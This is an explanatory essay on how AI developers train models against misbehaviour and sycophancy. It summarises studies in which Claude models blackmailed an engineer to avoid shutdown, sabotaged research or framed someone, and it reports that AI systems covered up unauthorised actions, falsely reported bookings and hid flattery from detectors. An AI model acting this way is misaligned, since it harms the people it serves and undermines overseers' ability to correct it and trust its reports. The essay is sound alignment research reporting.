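The most detailed evidence on principle-based training concerns blackmail, not flattery. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail him with evidence of his affair. In others, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

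The researchers attribute the misbehavior mostly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model had tools and faced a threat, it apparently drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced similar dilemmas and resisted the temptation, but this lowered the average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples by their scores from the preference model used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think those scores didn't reflect how good the behaviour was in such unfamiliar situations.

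They then gave the model writing the examples a system prompt that encouraged openness and ethical reflection, and removed that prompt before training. The rate fell to about 3%. The assistant had resisted the temptation in the earlier examples too, but in the new ones it was more likely to reason about its values.

Training on ordinary conversations, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice without using tools or acting on its own, required far less data. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misalignment to about 1%, as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas did. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

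The two datasets worked about equally well on the dilemmas themselves, but the model trained on advice behaved best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on test-like cases didn't reduce misalignment in held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. This kind of training mainly hides a problem, because it removes a warning sign for developers but leaves most of the misbehaviour.

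Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models further on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large, carefully built set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations, for instance by setting boundaries or managing self-criticism, and none was written to address blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

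Since behaviour improved in situations the data didn't cover, the training must have changed more than one habit. It may not have changed everything, though, because models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it. They also didn't test flattery separately, so we don't know whether an assistant trained this way would be more willing to criticise a bad poem.

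### When stories about good AI made little difference

OpenAI tried a related approach with less success. It trained copies of one model on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs behaved either well or badly. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through the same training in reasoning.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples at the top. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one benchmark about human well-being, bad examples led to better behaviour. In tests where the models acted as agents, including the impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

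OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so a lack of reasons probably wasn't the problem. But they described AIs in general, in a fairly narrow range of scenarios, while Anthropic's described one named character in many situations. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which would explain why bad examples sometimes helped.

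In Anthropic's later *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One reason Lindsey gives for the team's new priorities is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. By then, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5.

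The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found datasets that carried over to particular tests after trying many that didn't, so their success doesn't mean that a new dataset will usually carry over.

### Subtracting agreement from the reward

Developers can also keep human ratings and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the trained model that stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. The solution is to subtract a penalty, $\lambda$, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief.

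Let $m_1$ be the average weight, $e^{\beta r}$, of the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of its correcting ones. The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The rate of agreement stays the same if this makes the two averages equal, which gives

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero where the reward already favours correction. In the earlier example, raters picked the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs, so $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^\beta$ and the penalty is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With this penalty, a model that agrees 30% of the time before training still agrees 30% of the time afterwards. Without it, the rate would rise to 76% at β = 5.

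The smallest sufficient penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy a model already has after SFT, as the open models in Yang and colleagues' study did. A larger penalty could reduce it.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply agreement through what they emphasise or leave out, and a detector may not distinguish a soft endorsement from neutrality.

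A variation on the example shows what could go wrong. Of the 30% of answers that agree at the start, suppose 20 percentage points are open agreement and 10 are subtle agreement that the detector misses. Raters like both equally. With a penalty of 0.41 on what the detector finds, training at β = 5 has this effect:

| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 20% | 12% |
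| Subtle agreement | 10% | 46% |
| Correction | 70% | 42% |

Total agreement has almost doubled, to 58%, even though the detector shows a two-fifths drop in sycophancy. The penalty helped, because the total would have been 76% without it, but much of the remaining flattery is now where the developers can't see it.

The detector also has to identify which beliefs are false. If the penalty applies to all agreement, it can train a model to contradict users who are right. Suppose the user is right, the starting model agrees 90% of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 90% of mixed pairs. A penalty of 0.41 does little harm, but with a penalty of 3, the rate of agreement falls to 80% at β = 1 and to 14% at β = 5.

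Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact correction in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from a reward model's score. When they then selected the best of N answers, the selected answers were less sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman also showed that a simple probe could find the signal in a network's internal activity, so a detector doesn't have to be another large model.

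This kind of selection filters out sycophantic answers but doesn't remove whatever produces them. Training against the same signal would be a harder test, because the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### Asking people after the consequences

A person who rates advice immediately can judge only how good it seems. The assistant can make it seem better by improving the advice or by overselling it. Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed collecting feedback after the consequences are known. They had a language model simulate the consequences, since waiting for real ones would slow training.

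The false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiments show why it matters when users rate an assistant. Suppose one user gives 9 out of 10 to an assistant that falsely reports a successful booking, and another gives 4 to one that admits the tool failed. After arriving at a hotel that has no reservation, the first user might lower the rating to 1. The second user had time to book elsewhere and might raise the rating to 7. A model trained on the initial ratings learns to lie about the booking, while one trained on the later ratings learns to tell the truth.

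Liang and colleagues found that models trained with this hindsight served users' real goals better than models trained on immediate feedback. The method removes the reward for a false promise that is certain to be exposed, but it does less about flattery whose harm stays hidden. For example, a user may lose a friend after a chatbot assures them they were right in a quarrel, and never connect the two.

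If the simulator underestimates the harm in some kind of advice, training on simulated consequences will favour that advice. The model's reward still comes from a person's rating, so the model could learn to seek the approval people give after seeing those consequences. That would usually be better for the user than seeking immediate approval.

### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

In a 2023 study of Google's PaLM models, Wei and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't rely on ratings. They took simple claims with known answers and added to each a user's opinion that was unrelated to whether the claim was true. They then briefly fine-tuned the models on the correct answers.

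It matters that users' opinions in the training data are unrelated to whether the claims are true. If every user were wrong, a model could get every answer right by contradicting them. If users are right half the time, always agreeing and always disagreeing both give 50% accuracy, so only a model that judges the claim can do better.

Wei and colleagues also removed claims that a model couldn't judge when the prompt left out the user's opinion, because training on them might have taught it to guess. Fine-tuning made the models less likely to repeat users' views, including on prompts unlike the training examples.

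This is good evidence that training can weaken a model's habit of copying users' opinions. But the users in these examples stated their views once and didn't argue, cry or ask for praise, and later work gives reasons to expect the training to work less well in some of those cases. Models that resist a claim in the prompt may still give in when the user objects, and steering a model away from agreement can leave its praise unchanged.

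### What OpenAI wants in place of approval

Developers who change the training signal must also decide what it should reward. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

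OpenAI's revised Model Spec rejects approval as a target. According to the text quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally, or "optimizes for immediate approval", fails where people need it most. The Spec also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and raise those points without treating its prediction as the user's decision.

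For the plan to sell snack boxes at a £3 loss, this means the model should point out the loss and let the user decide. Praising the plan would win approval, while refusing to help would replace the user's judgement with the model's. OpenAI's explanation of the Spec, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

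To turn a description like this into a training signal, someone has to judge whether an answer was faithful to the user's intent, and a judge can mistake a pleasing answer for a faithful one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they teach little about hard cases. Hard cases matter here because when an answer is both honest and welcome, a model could give it either to be faithful or to win approval.

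The Spec also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. A model that followed this rule would have less reason to behave differently when it thinks someone is grading it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the revised Spec and is exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

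### Do positive preferences always produce sycophancy?

A more radical proposal is to stop asking which answer is better. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that sycophancy is built into such comparisons, so no amount of preference data can solve the problem. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and many other things that affect one another. A single choice between two answers loses most of this information but still captures agreement with the user, because agreement often accompanies quality.

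Cheng instead recommends asking what is wrong with an answer. Someone can check for factual errors and safety violations separately, and each new prohibition narrows the range of acceptable answers. As support, Cheng cites a method that penalises wrong solutions to maths problems without rewarding right ones, yet matches standard reinforcement learning.

The evidence shows that preferences don't always produce sycophancy. When the user was mistaken, the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts. Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in on factual questions, and people's choices in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to invalid personal and moral claims.

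Cheng also states that Claude's constitution makes it less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, citing Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study. In that study, however, Claude 1.3 backed down far more often than GPT-4 when challenged. The results also can't isolate the effect of a constitution, because Claude 2's reward model had learned partly from human judgements.

Positive and negative signals are also more alike than they look. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, "answer A is better than answer B" and "answer B is worse than answer A" are the same data. If users mark unwelcome corrections as wrong, training only on their rejections will make the model correct users less and agree with them more. Removing people doesn't guarantee a better result either. Olmo 3's labels were based only on model size, and it still learned to back down when trained on them.

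Prohibitions also have a loophole, because an answer that commits to nothing breaks very few rules. InstructGPT's evasive reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin contained almost no statement that a checker could mark as false. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to train this way, and would keep using preferences for them.

The argument still holds when raters can't tell that a claim is false. Collecting more of their comparisons won't teach a reward model to correct the claim, and asking them to list errors won't help much, since they would miss the same error. They need a way to check the claim, such as a reliable source, a test or enough time to see what happens.
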